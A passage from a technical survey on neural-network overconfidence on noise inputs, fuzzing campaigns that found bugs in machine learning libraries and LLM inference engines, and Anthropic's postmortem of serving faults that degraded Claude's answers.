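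Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to make a model less confident, only means α must be larger. Averaging several networks does not solve the problem either. According to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), the usual uncertainty measures for groups of ReLU networks also settle at fixed values as the inputs become extreme.

Real inputs usually have limits. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so α cannot grow without bound and the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem is more relevant to measurements with no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the result to models that take time as an input, and finds that predictions already reach their limiting form a few years beyond the data supplied.

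To see how much of the effect remains in images, Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for handwritten digits. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1 to make the inputs valid images again, and ordinarily trained networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. Scaling by 8.1 and capping at 1 leaves about seven values in eight at full brightness, which gives a nearly white picture with dark specks. Uniform noise would practically never produce such a picture, so a tester who samples only uniform noise would miss these confident mistakes.

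### Training a network to be unsure about noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour by training networks on noise images. Half of these were uniform noise and half were training images with the pixels shuffled, and they blurred all of them by a random amount and stretched the contrast. In their first method, CEDA, noise makes up half of each training batch, and the network learns to give every class the same probability on it. Their second method, ACET, changes each value in a noise image by up to 0.3 to find the version that gets the most confident prediction, then trains the network to give a low-confidence prediction on that version.

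The table gives the CIFAR-10 networks' average confidence in their top class. With ten classes, this can't be lower than 10%. "Adversarial noise" is noise that a search has changed by up to 0.3 per value to raise the confidence.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
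| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The error rate on test images was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with ACET. The CEDA network would have scored perfectly on a random noise test, even though it still made highly confident mistakes on images a short distance from the noise images tested. Neither CEDA nor ACET changed the confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training data much more than noise does. Low confidence on noise is therefore weak evidence that a network will have low confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

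Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason why adversarial noise is easy to find. They started from random noise images and used gradients to adjust each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the resulting images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary in about 20. If confident regions extend in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to one. The count may be inflated, because independent noise images already vary in nearly every dimension before they are adjusted.

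Noise can be close to a confident region and still lie outside it. Salvatore and colleagues also studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. White noise scored about 0.25 against a short description such as "an image of a cat", and natural images scored about 0.3, both well below the 0.6 threshold for a confident match. A gradient search starting from noise reached that threshold, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

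### What carries over to current architectures

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers ReLU and close variants, but many newer networks use smoother units such as GELU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides of the data. A single GELU unit grows steadily for large positive inputs and fades to zero for large negative ones. The network's output probably diverged on both sides because the weights feeding the units can be positive or negative, so some units grow whichever way the input moves.

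Layer normalisation makes a bigger difference. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 100 doesn't change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its average output bounded, however extreme the input. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. Small networks behaved as predicted. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training data, networks explained 50% of the variation in the target with layer normalisation and 31% without it.

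The guarantee depends on how training normally proceeds, because other weights fit the training data equally well but break the bound. A bounded output can also still be overconfident, since a lead of 10 between two class scores is enough for 99.995% confidence. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, normally include layer normalisation, so unlimited output growth is less of a concern. Experiments are still needed to determine how speech and language models respond to meaningless input.

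In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a more reassuring pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards the best constant answer, the one a model would give if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier trained on equally common classes, that means equal probabilities. The internal signals from unfamiliar inputs shrank through the layers, so the constants stored in the network had more influence on the output. The pattern held across eight datasets, for image networks and a text transformer, but there were exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

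This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about inputs of growing size, while Kang and colleagues mostly studied ordinary-sized inputs with unfamiliar content. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table fits both accounts. Its confidence fell from 94.9% on test images to 82.5% on noise, which is closer to 10% but still far above it.

If a model's predictions drift towards a constant, its designers can influence which constant. Kang and colleagues trained some models to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Declining is the best choice when a model has no information about the correct label, so the models' predictions moved towards declining as the images became less familiar.

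## Bug-finding campaigns against machine learning libraries

Most machine learning programs use a library for their arithmetic. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most widely used, each offer well over a thousand functions, which users normally call from Python. The calculation usually happens in a kernel, a piece of C++ code, and many functions have one kernel for the ordinary processor (CPU) and another for the graphics card (GPU). In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran large campaigns against the libraries and reported the faults they found to the developers.

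### From random bytes to a function call

A coverage-guided fuzzer such as LibFuzzer produces strings of bytes, but a library function expects tensors, so a small program called a test harness has to convert the bytes into tensors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) describes FlashFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to write a separate harness for each function from a template, ready-made conversion routines and the function's documentation. FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the other harnesses did not compile.

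Their worked example is `torch.fmod`, which divides every element of a tensor by a number, or by the matching element of a second tensor, and returns the remainders. The harness reads the bytes from LibFuzzer in order:

1. The first byte is 19 and sets the data type. There are twelve types to choose from, so the harness divides by 12 and takes the remainder, 7, which stands for 32-bit floating point.
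2. The second byte is 10 and sets the number of dimensions. Its remainder after division by 4 is 2.
3. The next eight bytes hold two sizes, each of which the harness reduces to a number below 16. They come out as 3 and 4.
4. The bytes after that supply the 3 × 4 = 12 values, at four bytes each.

The harness then calls the function on this tensor. Mutating a single byte can change the tensor's type or shape. If the first byte becomes 20, the type changes to 8-bit integers and the twelve values take up 12 bytes instead of 48. If the second byte becomes 11, the tensor gains a third dimension, and bytes that used to hold values now specify a size. LibFuzzer discards any input that the function rejects with an error, even if the input reached a new branch.

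`torch.fmod` crashed on one particular large negative integer with the message "Floating point exception", which Linux also prints for failed integer divisions. Such a crash ends the whole Python process, so the calling program can't catch it as it could an ordinary error. PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug.

Before reporting a crash, Qin and colleagues reran the harness on the saved bytes, checked where in the code it failed, and translated the input into a Python call. They reported the crash only if the Python call failed too. TensorFlow runs some input checks only in Python, so without this step they would have reported crashes that ordinary users cannot cause. Checking each suspected bug took them 10 to 30 minutes.

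### Getting past the input checks

A purely random call usually fails before the calculation starts. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that random inputs were valid only 13.9% of the time on average, and almost never valid for 11 of the 30 functions examined in detail.

Much of the difficulty in generating valid inputs comes from constraints between arguments. `torch.add`, which adds two tensors, compares their shapes from the last dimension backwards. At each position, the two sizes must be equal, or one of them must be 1 or missing. A tensor of shape (5, 3, 4, 1) can therefore be added to one of shape (3, 1, 1), but tensors of shapes (3, 4) and (2, 4) can't be added. If a tester draws each size uniformly from 1 to 16, two sizes are compatible with a probability of 46/256, or 18%. Two random two-dimensional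 tensors are then compatible 3.2% of the time, and two four-dimensional tensors only 0.1% of the time.

A harness can enforce a function's input rules. TensorFlow's `Conv2D`, which slides a filter over an image, needs four dimensions for both the image and the filter, and the filter's depth must match the number of colour channels in the image. The FlashFuzz harness fixes the number of dimensions and copies the channel count from one tensor to the other. On a sample of 100 functions per library, 65% of FlashFuzz's inputs were valid for PyTorch and 93% for TensorFlow. When Qin and colleagues withheld the documentation from the language model, the shares fell to 34% and 61%, but the fuzzer found just as many crashes. Without the ready-made conversion routines, the share of valid PyTorch inputs rose to 77%, but the fuzzer found no crashes. A fuzzer can easily reach a high share of valid inputs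 by sending the same few harmless tensors repeatedly.

Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, measured how relations between a function's arguments affect the share of valid test inputs. Their tool, VistaFuzz, uses a language model to turn the documentation into a list of requirements for each argument. It recognises three relations: two tensors must have the same shape, two tensors must have the same number format, or one argument must name a dimension of a tensor in another argument. Of the 7,718 functions they tested in twelve libraries, 40% had at least one such relation. Without these relations in the requirements, the share of valid inputs for those functions fell from above 95% to between 32% and 52%.

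Documentation also leaves out some rules. For example, PyTorch's manual omits the requirement that the output padding of `ConvTranspose2d` be smaller than its stride. Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, uses a language model to propose rules in a formal notation and discards every rule that a known valid input breaks. It passes the rest to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the rules at once. A solver tends to return the same solution or values at the edge of the permitted range, so Centaur forbids some of the values it has already used and picks a random range for each new one. About 98% of its PyTorch inputs and 99% of its TensorFlow inputs were valid.

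*Your Fix Is My Exploit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DFuzz, a tool that tests functions with inputs that other functions already guard against. For example, `torch.Tensor.abs_`, which replaces each number in a tensor with its absolute value, has a check that rejects complex numbers. A language model reads the code for this check and describes the edge case in general terms, as a complex tensor argument. DFuzz then tries the edge case on other functions that accept a tensor. A complex tensor exposed a previously unknown bug in `torch.all`. In a pilot test, GPT-3.5 described the edge case correctly for 70 of 73 checks.

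### Crashes and disagreements between CPU and GPU

FlashFuzz, Centaur and DFuzz use the same two oracles. One detects crashes, and the other compares a function's results on the CPU and GPU.

Qin and colleagues tested each function for eight hours and submitted 47 bug reports. Developers confirmed 41, rejected four, marked one as a duplicate and left one open. The published total of 42 new bugs consists of the confirmed reports and the open one. Developers had fixed eight. In 14 of the 42 cases, the CPU and GPU versions behaved differently. For instance, `BiasAdd`, which adds a fixed number to each column of a table, worked on the CPU but aborted on the GPU. Most of the other cases were crashes.

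Another bug made `torch.combinations` hang. The fuzzer called it to list every way of choosing ten items from eleven, with repeats allowed and order ignored, which gives 184,756 combinations. The code built all 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) ordered selections before discarding the duplicates. Other users later reported similar problems with the function.

Naziri and colleagues reported 26 bugs, of which seven were crashes and the rest were differences between CPU and GPU results. Developers confirmed 18, rejected four and had fixed one, in which only one of the two devices returned NaN. In one of the rejected reports, the two results differed by more than a billion. The developers attributed this to the different linear algebra libraries used by the CPU and GPU versions. Some matrix problems magnify rounding errors enormously, so such a gap can be legitimate, but Naziri and colleagues did not accept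 that their report was a false alarm.

DFuzz found 37 bugs. Developers had fixed eight and reproduced another 19, which they were still investigating. Edge cases taken from PyTorch's source code led to 27 bugs in TensorFlow, so the two libraries evidently have some weaknesses in common. Three earlier fuzzers had missed at least 20 of the 37 bugs, which were already present in the older versions they tested.

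### Memory errors without a crash

A GPU kernel that writes outside its own memory may overwrite other data without stopping the program. To catch such errors, *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran every test under Compute Sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that checks GPU memory accesses. Two people spent about a month writing 45 constraints by hand for 13 operators, including convolution and pooling. A solver then produced settings that satisfied the constraints. In each round, GPU-Fuzz picked one setting at random and ruled out its current value, which pushed the solver towards untried combinations.

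They found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a library from China. Seven were faulty memory accesses, and five of those corrupted memory without any error message. One bug appeared in a transposed convolution, an operation that can enlarge an image, when the stride was 200 in both directions. The calculation involved more than the roughly 2.1 billion elements that a 32-bit integer can count. The code truncated the count to 32 bits and used the wrong number to divide the work among the GPU's threads. Some threads then wrote outside the memory reserved for the result.

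PyTorch's rules allow a stride of 200, but few people would write a test that uses one. Compute Sanitizer also misses bugs in which a kernel calculates the wrong number but stores it in the right place.

### Comparing one library with another

Comparing a function's CPU and GPU outputs misses a bug when both kernels follow the same wrong formula. In *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared different libraries instead. Their tool, XAMT, matches functions that do the same job under different names, such as `torch.clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`. It keeps a group of matched functions only if their outputs all agree on an ordinary input. Across seven libraries, this left 676 groups containing 2,563 functions in total.

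XAMT fuzzed each group of functions for 60 seconds with ordinary numbers, extreme numbers, NaN and Inf, favouring mutations that increased the differences between their results. It flagged an input if one function crashed while another succeeded, or if their outputs differed in shape, in the positions of NaN and Inf, or by more than 0.001. With purely random mutation instead of this guided search, and the same time limit, it reached the conditions for 47 of the 72 final cases. The comparison favours the guided search, which had produced the list of 72.

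Only four of the 72 cases were crashes. The other 68 were inconsistent results, and some of them were plainly wrong:

- TensorFlow's inverse error function returned infinity for the largest 32-bit number below 1, where the correct value is about 3.83.
- A Keras function for checking whether two numbers are close answered that infinity is not close to itself.
- A JAX function that arranges a list of numbers into a matrix filled the entire matrix with NaN because one entry was NaN.

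Developers have fixed all three. Duan and colleagues also replayed 50 of the inconsistent cases on both CPU and GPU and found no differences between the devices, so a tester using only the CPU–GPU oracle could have missed all 50.

Disagreement between libraries does not show which one is wrong, so the researchers consulted the documentation and, where possible, the established numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. This works only if those references are correct. VistaFuzz, which checks for infinite results where the documentation implies a finite one, found that SciPy's `i0`, a function common in physics and signal processing, returns infinity at 713. The true value is about 6.7 × 10³⁰⁷, which just fits into a 64-bit floating-point number, but the code first computes e⁷¹³, which is too large. NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore have the same fault, so comparing the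 seven libraries would not expose it.

### Oracles taken from old bug reports

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, looked for silent faults that no general oracle covers. Their tool, TransFuzz, processed 7,466 old problem reports about PyTorch. A language model extracts the faulty function, the situation that triggered the fault and the check that exposed it from each suitable report. TransFuzz then searches for functions with a similar purpose, and the language model writes a test program for each, with its own oracle. In one old report, a function that checks whether the GPU supports a certain 16-bit number format had raised an error on machines with no GPU instead of returning false. TransFuzz found the same mistake in the equivalent function for another type of hardware. These tests are less random than the others because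 a language model chooses the inputs.

The campaign found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch and 48 crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs, and 23 of them had been in PyTorch for more than three years. The silent bugs varied widely, including seven wrong or misleading messages and only five wrong outputs or gradients.

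An oracle written for one function can be false for another. In an old bug report, a × b and b × a gave different results after PyTorch had compiled the code. TransFuzz applied the same check to `torch.fmod`, for which swapping the arguments is supposed to change the result. A language model that later reviews each finding caught this mistake, but 28.6% of the suspected silent bugs that passed its review were false alarms. PyTorch's developers gave one of these false alarms high priority and concluded only after several rounds of discussion that the difference was acceptable rounding.

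### The weight of the bug counts

The table shows how developers had responded by the time each group published. "Confirmed" includes bugs that developers had already fixed and, for DFuzz, the 19 that they had only reproduced.

| Tool | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashFuzz | 47 | 41 | 8 |
| DFuzz | 37 | 27 | 8 |
| Centaur | 26 | 18 | 1 |
| GPU-Fuzz | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| XAMT | 72 | 25 | 23 |
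| VistaFuzz | 74 | 47 | 38 |

Confirmation from developers is good evidence that a reported bug is real, though its absence is only weak evidence against the bug. Keras's developers fixed all seven bugs XAMT found in their library, while all 27 reports to MindSpore were still waiting for a decision. The share of confirmed bugs therefore depends on which libraries researchers test and how long they wait before publishing.

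The totals also depend on how researchers merge duplicates. Duan and colleagues made 74 reports from the 121 cases VistaFuzz flagged, but these describe only 48 distinct kinds of defect. The overflow in `i0` and a closely related function accounts for 17 of the reports. TransFuzz's 48 crashes include 19 in MindSpore that share two problem reports. Li and colleagues counted about 106 bugs in each four-hour run of GPU-Fuzz on PyTorch but listed only seven distinct PyTorch bugs, so most of the 106 were almost certainly repeats.

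The campaigns differ just as widely in testing time and software version. FlashFuzz tested each of 1,813 functions for eight hours, or more than 14,000 hours in total, while XAMT's campaign took about 12 hours. GPU-Fuzz tested PyTorch 2.3.1, although FlashFuzz had used version 2.7.0 the year before, so some of the bugs GPU-Fuzz found may no longer have existed in the newer version.

Direct comparisons between fuzzers look more reliable, but they depend on which functions the researchers choose. TitanFuzz is an older tool that has a language model write whole test programs. In the TransFuzz study, it found no crashes in PyTorch 2.6, while TransFuzz found 25. But Zhang and colleagues had made sure the target list included the functions where TransFuzz had found its bugs. The VistaFuzz study tested the tools on 27 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow that other people had reported and developers had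 later fixed. TitanFuzz detected eight of the 16 crashes among them, more than any other tool, and tied with VistaFuzz for first overall.

The same benchmark gives a rare measure of how many bugs fuzzers miss, because the total was known in advance. Each bug needed only a single function call and produced a crash, a NaN or an infinity. The tools were given the functions to test and had five 60-second attempts at each. The best two still found only 12 of the 27 bugs. Longer runs might have found more, but a brief campaign that finds nothing in a function is poor evidence that the function is free of bugs.

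### Crashes on invalid input

Researchers disagree about whether to count a crash if the input broke the function's rules. Some argue against it because the caller made the mistake and developers have more urgent work. Duan and colleagues designed VistaFuzz to generate inputs that follow the documented rules, so that nobody could blame a failure on the test data.

The opposing argument is that a library should respond to bad input with an error message. A crash stops the whole program, and a write outside the permitted memory may give an attacker access. Twelve of the bugs TransFuzz found received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and eleven of those were crashes. Most were rated medium severity, and none scored above 4.8 out of 10.

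As with the Unix utilities, the seriousness of a bug depends largely on who could supply the input that triggers it. A model's designer normally chooses the stride of a convolution, so a bug triggered by an absurd stride mainly affects the designer. But the values in a tensor, and sometimes its shape, can come from strangers, for example when a model server passes on requests from the internet.

The line between valid and invalid inputs is often unclear. Centaur crashed PyTorch by calling `native_channel_shuffle` to divide two channels into three groups. The call makes little sense, but the documentation did not forbid it, so Naziri and colleagues counted the input as valid. A stricter reader could call it invalid and exclude the bug from the total.

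### Faults that these tests miss

Some fuzzers test a library through whole models. They take an existing neural network, randomly change its layers, weights or inputs, and run the result in several libraries to look for crashes, NaN values and outputs that differ between libraries. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this method finds the faults that developers care about. They collected 3,000 reports that developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore had marked as important, and sorted them into seven main types and 21 subtypes.

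The existing tools could detect important faults in five of the seven types but only eight of the 21 subtypes. They produced many duplicate reports of crashes and NaN values, and rarely found inconsistent results. They were weakest on performance problems during training, such as abnormal values of the loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce. The most common subtype of important fault involved managing resources such as GPU memory. A test that runs a model once and compares the outputs is unlikely to detect memory that a program fails to release over hours of training.

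Many of the mutated models were also unlike anything an engineer would build. Some failed only because they broke the library's rules, which wasted the testers' time. Developers ignored most of the reported faults or rated them as trivial, often because they were too far from real use. Mu and colleagues then made the mutations resemble changes that engineers make, and added checks for speed and memory use. They found seven new faults, four of which developers confirmed as high priority.

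Their figures concern whole models. A fuzzer that tests single functions reaches many functions that no mutated model would use, but it misses faults that need a sequence of calls. According to the VistaFuzz study, TitanFuzz had earlier found that PyTorch's matrix exponential loses a NaN on the GPU only when its input comes directly from a logarithm. VistaFuzz would not find this fault because it builds each input from scratch for one function at a time.

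## Language-model servers and deployed products: random workloads, bug reports and incidents

A language model usually runs inside an inference engine, a program that loads the model, accepts requests and returns text. For each word of an answer, the engine makes many calls to library functions while dividing memory and processor time among many users. Bug reports and incident reports record how engines fail in use, so they show which conditions a random test would have to reproduce.

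### Bug reports from five engines

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied five open-source engines. Llama.cpp and MLC-LLM also run on personal devices, vLLM and DeepSpeed are built for data centres, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM runs on both large and small servers. On 1 December 2024, the projects' public lists of problem reports held 2,488 closed reports with a bug label. Liu and colleagues drew a random sample from each engine's reports, 958 in all, and removed feature requests, user mistakes and reports with too little detail. They worked out the symptoms and causes of the remaining 929 bugs by hand, which took more than 500 hours. A few bugs had more than one symptom.

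| Symptom | All bugs | While serving requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| A feature does not work | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Internal error without any warning | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

Crashes make up 65% of the symptoms. Many of them happened during installation, for example because a file was missing. Among the 664 symptoms that appeared while the engine was loading models or answering requests, the share falls to 55%. A tester who looked only for crashes and hangs would miss 271 of these, or 41%.

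In 102 cases the engine produced text that users recognised as wrong. The text contained garbled characters (37 cases), made no sense (20), varied even with all randomness switched off (17), had an abnormal length (15) or repeated itself (13). A program can check for most of these signs without knowing the right answer. Liu and colleagues tried this on llama.cpp by automatically generating combinations of settings. They found two new bugs, a crash and an answer of the wrong length, and developers fixed both.

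The percentages describe the sample better than engines in general. vLLM had 48% of the labelled reports but only 31% of the bugs studied. The reports also include only faults that users noticed. A crash is obvious, but users can easily blame a slightly worse answer on the model, so the true share of bugs that produce wrong output is probably higher.

### Wrong answers without an error message

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, looked for such hidden faults in vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine. They searched problem reports for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage" and found 90 silent errors, of which developers had resolved 70. In about 44% of the resolved cases, the text looked normal but the model scored worse on standard tests. Numerical precision was the cause in 19%. In the broader study by Liu and colleagues, numerical faults were only 17 of 1,053 recorded causes,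 and one of those was a mix-up between microseconds and seconds. That study contains few rounding faults because most of the problems it collected were crashes, which rounding seldom causes.

A silent error in the vLLM server lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When a user asked for the total price of a sandwich order, a reference implementation of the model correctly added 15 + 3 + 2 = 20, but vLLM produced 15 + 15 + 15 = 45. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before they found that vLLM was misusing sliding window attention, a technique that limits how much of the preceding text some layers of the model can use.

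Gu and colleagues built a tool that runs the same prompt through a suspect engine and a trusted reference, then compares the intermediate results of each component. To avoid mistaking rounding for a bug, it computes an error ratio:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / ‖X_R − Y_R‖

X_T is the suspect engine's result, X_R is the reference's result at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's result at full precision. The bars measure the size of a difference, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the engine's error is about as large as ordinary rounding. If the ratio jumps at one component and stays high afterwards, that component is probably the source of the error. This works better than a fixed tolerance in differential testing because the allowance adapts to each component's rounding error.

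On a set of known errors, the tool identified the right component on the first attempt 80% of the time. It also diagnosed four new errors, which developers confirmed. However, it needs a prompt that already produces a bad answer, and that prompt has to be found by other means.

### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described three faults that had degraded the answers of its Claude models for several weeks. According to the postmortem, Claude runs on NVIDIA graphics cards, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations.

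The earliest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users received many bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

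On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the TPU servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to words or symbols that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault was numerical. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the server then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, Claude's servers draw only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%. Finding these tokens requires sorting numbers spread over many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, but the compiler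 converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

Suppose, for example, that the top token has a probability of 0.4010, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.4004. One step works in 32 bits and records the maximum as 0.4010. The next step keeps only tokens whose stored bfloat16 probability is at least that maximum, so it discards the top token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

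Anthropic's engineers added a workaround, and on 26 August 2025 they replaced it with what they believed was a proper repair. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Its designers had accepted small mistakes among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault also appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method and moved some other calculations to 32 bits.

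Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried each change on a small group of servers, but none of this revealed the faults. The company says this was partly because the evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude can recover from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made them look like random variation, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

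A benchmark can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. As a rough example, suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, and accuracy there is 30 percentage points lower. The expected score falls by 0.24 points, but the score's standard error is about 1.3 points. The benchmark would need roughly 110,000 questions for the fall to be twice the standard error.

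Checking the routing directly would have taken far fewer tests. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about 375 independently chosen requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that is misrouted. The requests would have to come from separate conversations, because follow-up messages go to the same server as the first. In the first weeks of the incident, then, Anthropic needed a rule that recognised the fault rather than more tests. On Google's cloud service, where fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted, the same check would have needed at least 750,000 requests. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters and plans to evaluate answer quality continuously on the servers that customers use.

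### Fuzzing a server with overlapping requests

Some faults in language-model serving engines depend on other users' requests, so a benchmark that sends one question at a time cannot expose them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests engines with schedules of multiple requests. Engines batch unrelated requests to use the hardware efficiently. They also store intermediate results in a key-value cache (KV cache) and may reuse them when another request begins with the same text. If the engine mismanages this sharing, one valid request can corrupt the answer to another.

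GRIEF works in four steps:

1. It takes a trace, which is a timed list of events. For example, a client might send request A at the start, send request B five milliseconds later, and cancel A after another fifteen. A label on each request identifies its prompt, so GRIEF can repeat the same prompt under different conditions.
2. It mutates the trace. It can shift the times, add or remove events such as cancellations and lost connections, or splice parts of several traces together. One kind of splicing puts a part that fills the cache just before a part that places it under heavy load.
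3. It runs the trace on a live server and records delays, errors, memory use and changes in the cache. Traces that cause anomalies or heavy load become seeds for further mutation.
4. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions, without randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the new answers with the old ones.

The comparison has to allow for harmless differences. Floating-point sums can change slightly with the order of addition, which batch size affects. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by the company Thinking Machines that changing server load, and with it batch size, is the main reason identical prompts receive different answers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change completely.

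GRIEF therefore examines the first token that differs. If y is the original token and y′ is the token from the replay, it calculates

Δ = ln P(y′) − ln P(y)

using the probabilities from the replay. It dismisses the difference as harmless if y is among the replay's most probable candidates and Δ is below a chosen tolerance. With probabilities of 0.49 for the new token and 0.48 for the old one, Δ is 0.02, which rounding can easily explain. With 0.95 and 0.001, Δ is 6.9, and a fault in the server is a more plausible explanation. The rule will miss a corrupted cache that shifts the probabilities only slightly.

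Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of them confirmed by developers and two listed in the CVE catalogue. Their breakdown by type covers only 13, with seven cases of corrupted shared data, four of severe slowdown and two of crashing or hanging. It includes all ten confirmed cases, so the two it leaves out are presumably unconfirmed. An oracle limited to crashes and hangs would have missed 11 of the 13.

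One of the crashes appeared within about two minutes, after fewer than 200 rounds. SGLang can serve customised versions of a model by loading adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A burst of requests for different adapters, while the cache was nearly full, left the scheduler with a wrong list of the adapters in memory. Every request in the 53-event trace was valid. The server kept answering for a while before it stopped, so its log contained little information about the cause, but replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. *CVE-2026-10300*, an entry in the OSV database of flaws in open-source software, describes a matching fault in the same version and component of SGLang.

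A slowdown in vLLM was almost as disruptive. Eight clients waited a median of 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, until another client began sending a particular kind of valid request, one at a time. In the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the original clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The operating system had repeatedly paused the loop that handles everyone's requests. The server reported no error, and speeds returned to normal as soon as the extra requests stopped.

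The campaigns used one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a single graphics card. A small model allows more traces per hour and runs much of the same cache and scheduler code as a larger one. But the runs could not expose faults that occur only when a model is split across several machines. Zhao and colleagues also did not run purely random traces for comparison, so it is unclear how much the feedback from the server helped.

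### Corrupted cache or ordinary rounding?

The most alarming result was that one request to vLLM could change the model's answer to another. Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic problems alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request meant to trigger the fault. In one problem, a mother-to-be receives 24 baby outfits, then twice that number, then another 15. When the problem was sent alone, the model correctly answered 87. Alongside the trigger, it answered 63 in all ten trials because it left out the original 24. Ordinary requests did not change the answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the trigger made the server use stale cache data.

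An August 2026 update to the CVE record in the database GCVE (2026) includes a third party's objection that harmless rounding could explain the difference. Requests that arrive at different times form batches of different shapes, which may use different kernels and so round differently. According to the update, a proposed patch did not fix the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last modified in late October, still marks the flaw as disputed and rates its severity at 2.9 out of 10.

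Rounding could also explain some of the evidence for corruption. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit. They took this as evidence that the trigger was not passing instructions or text to the other request. But rounding that depends on batch shape would also stay the same whatever the text. The ordinary requests are a good control only if their batches had the same shape as the trigger's.

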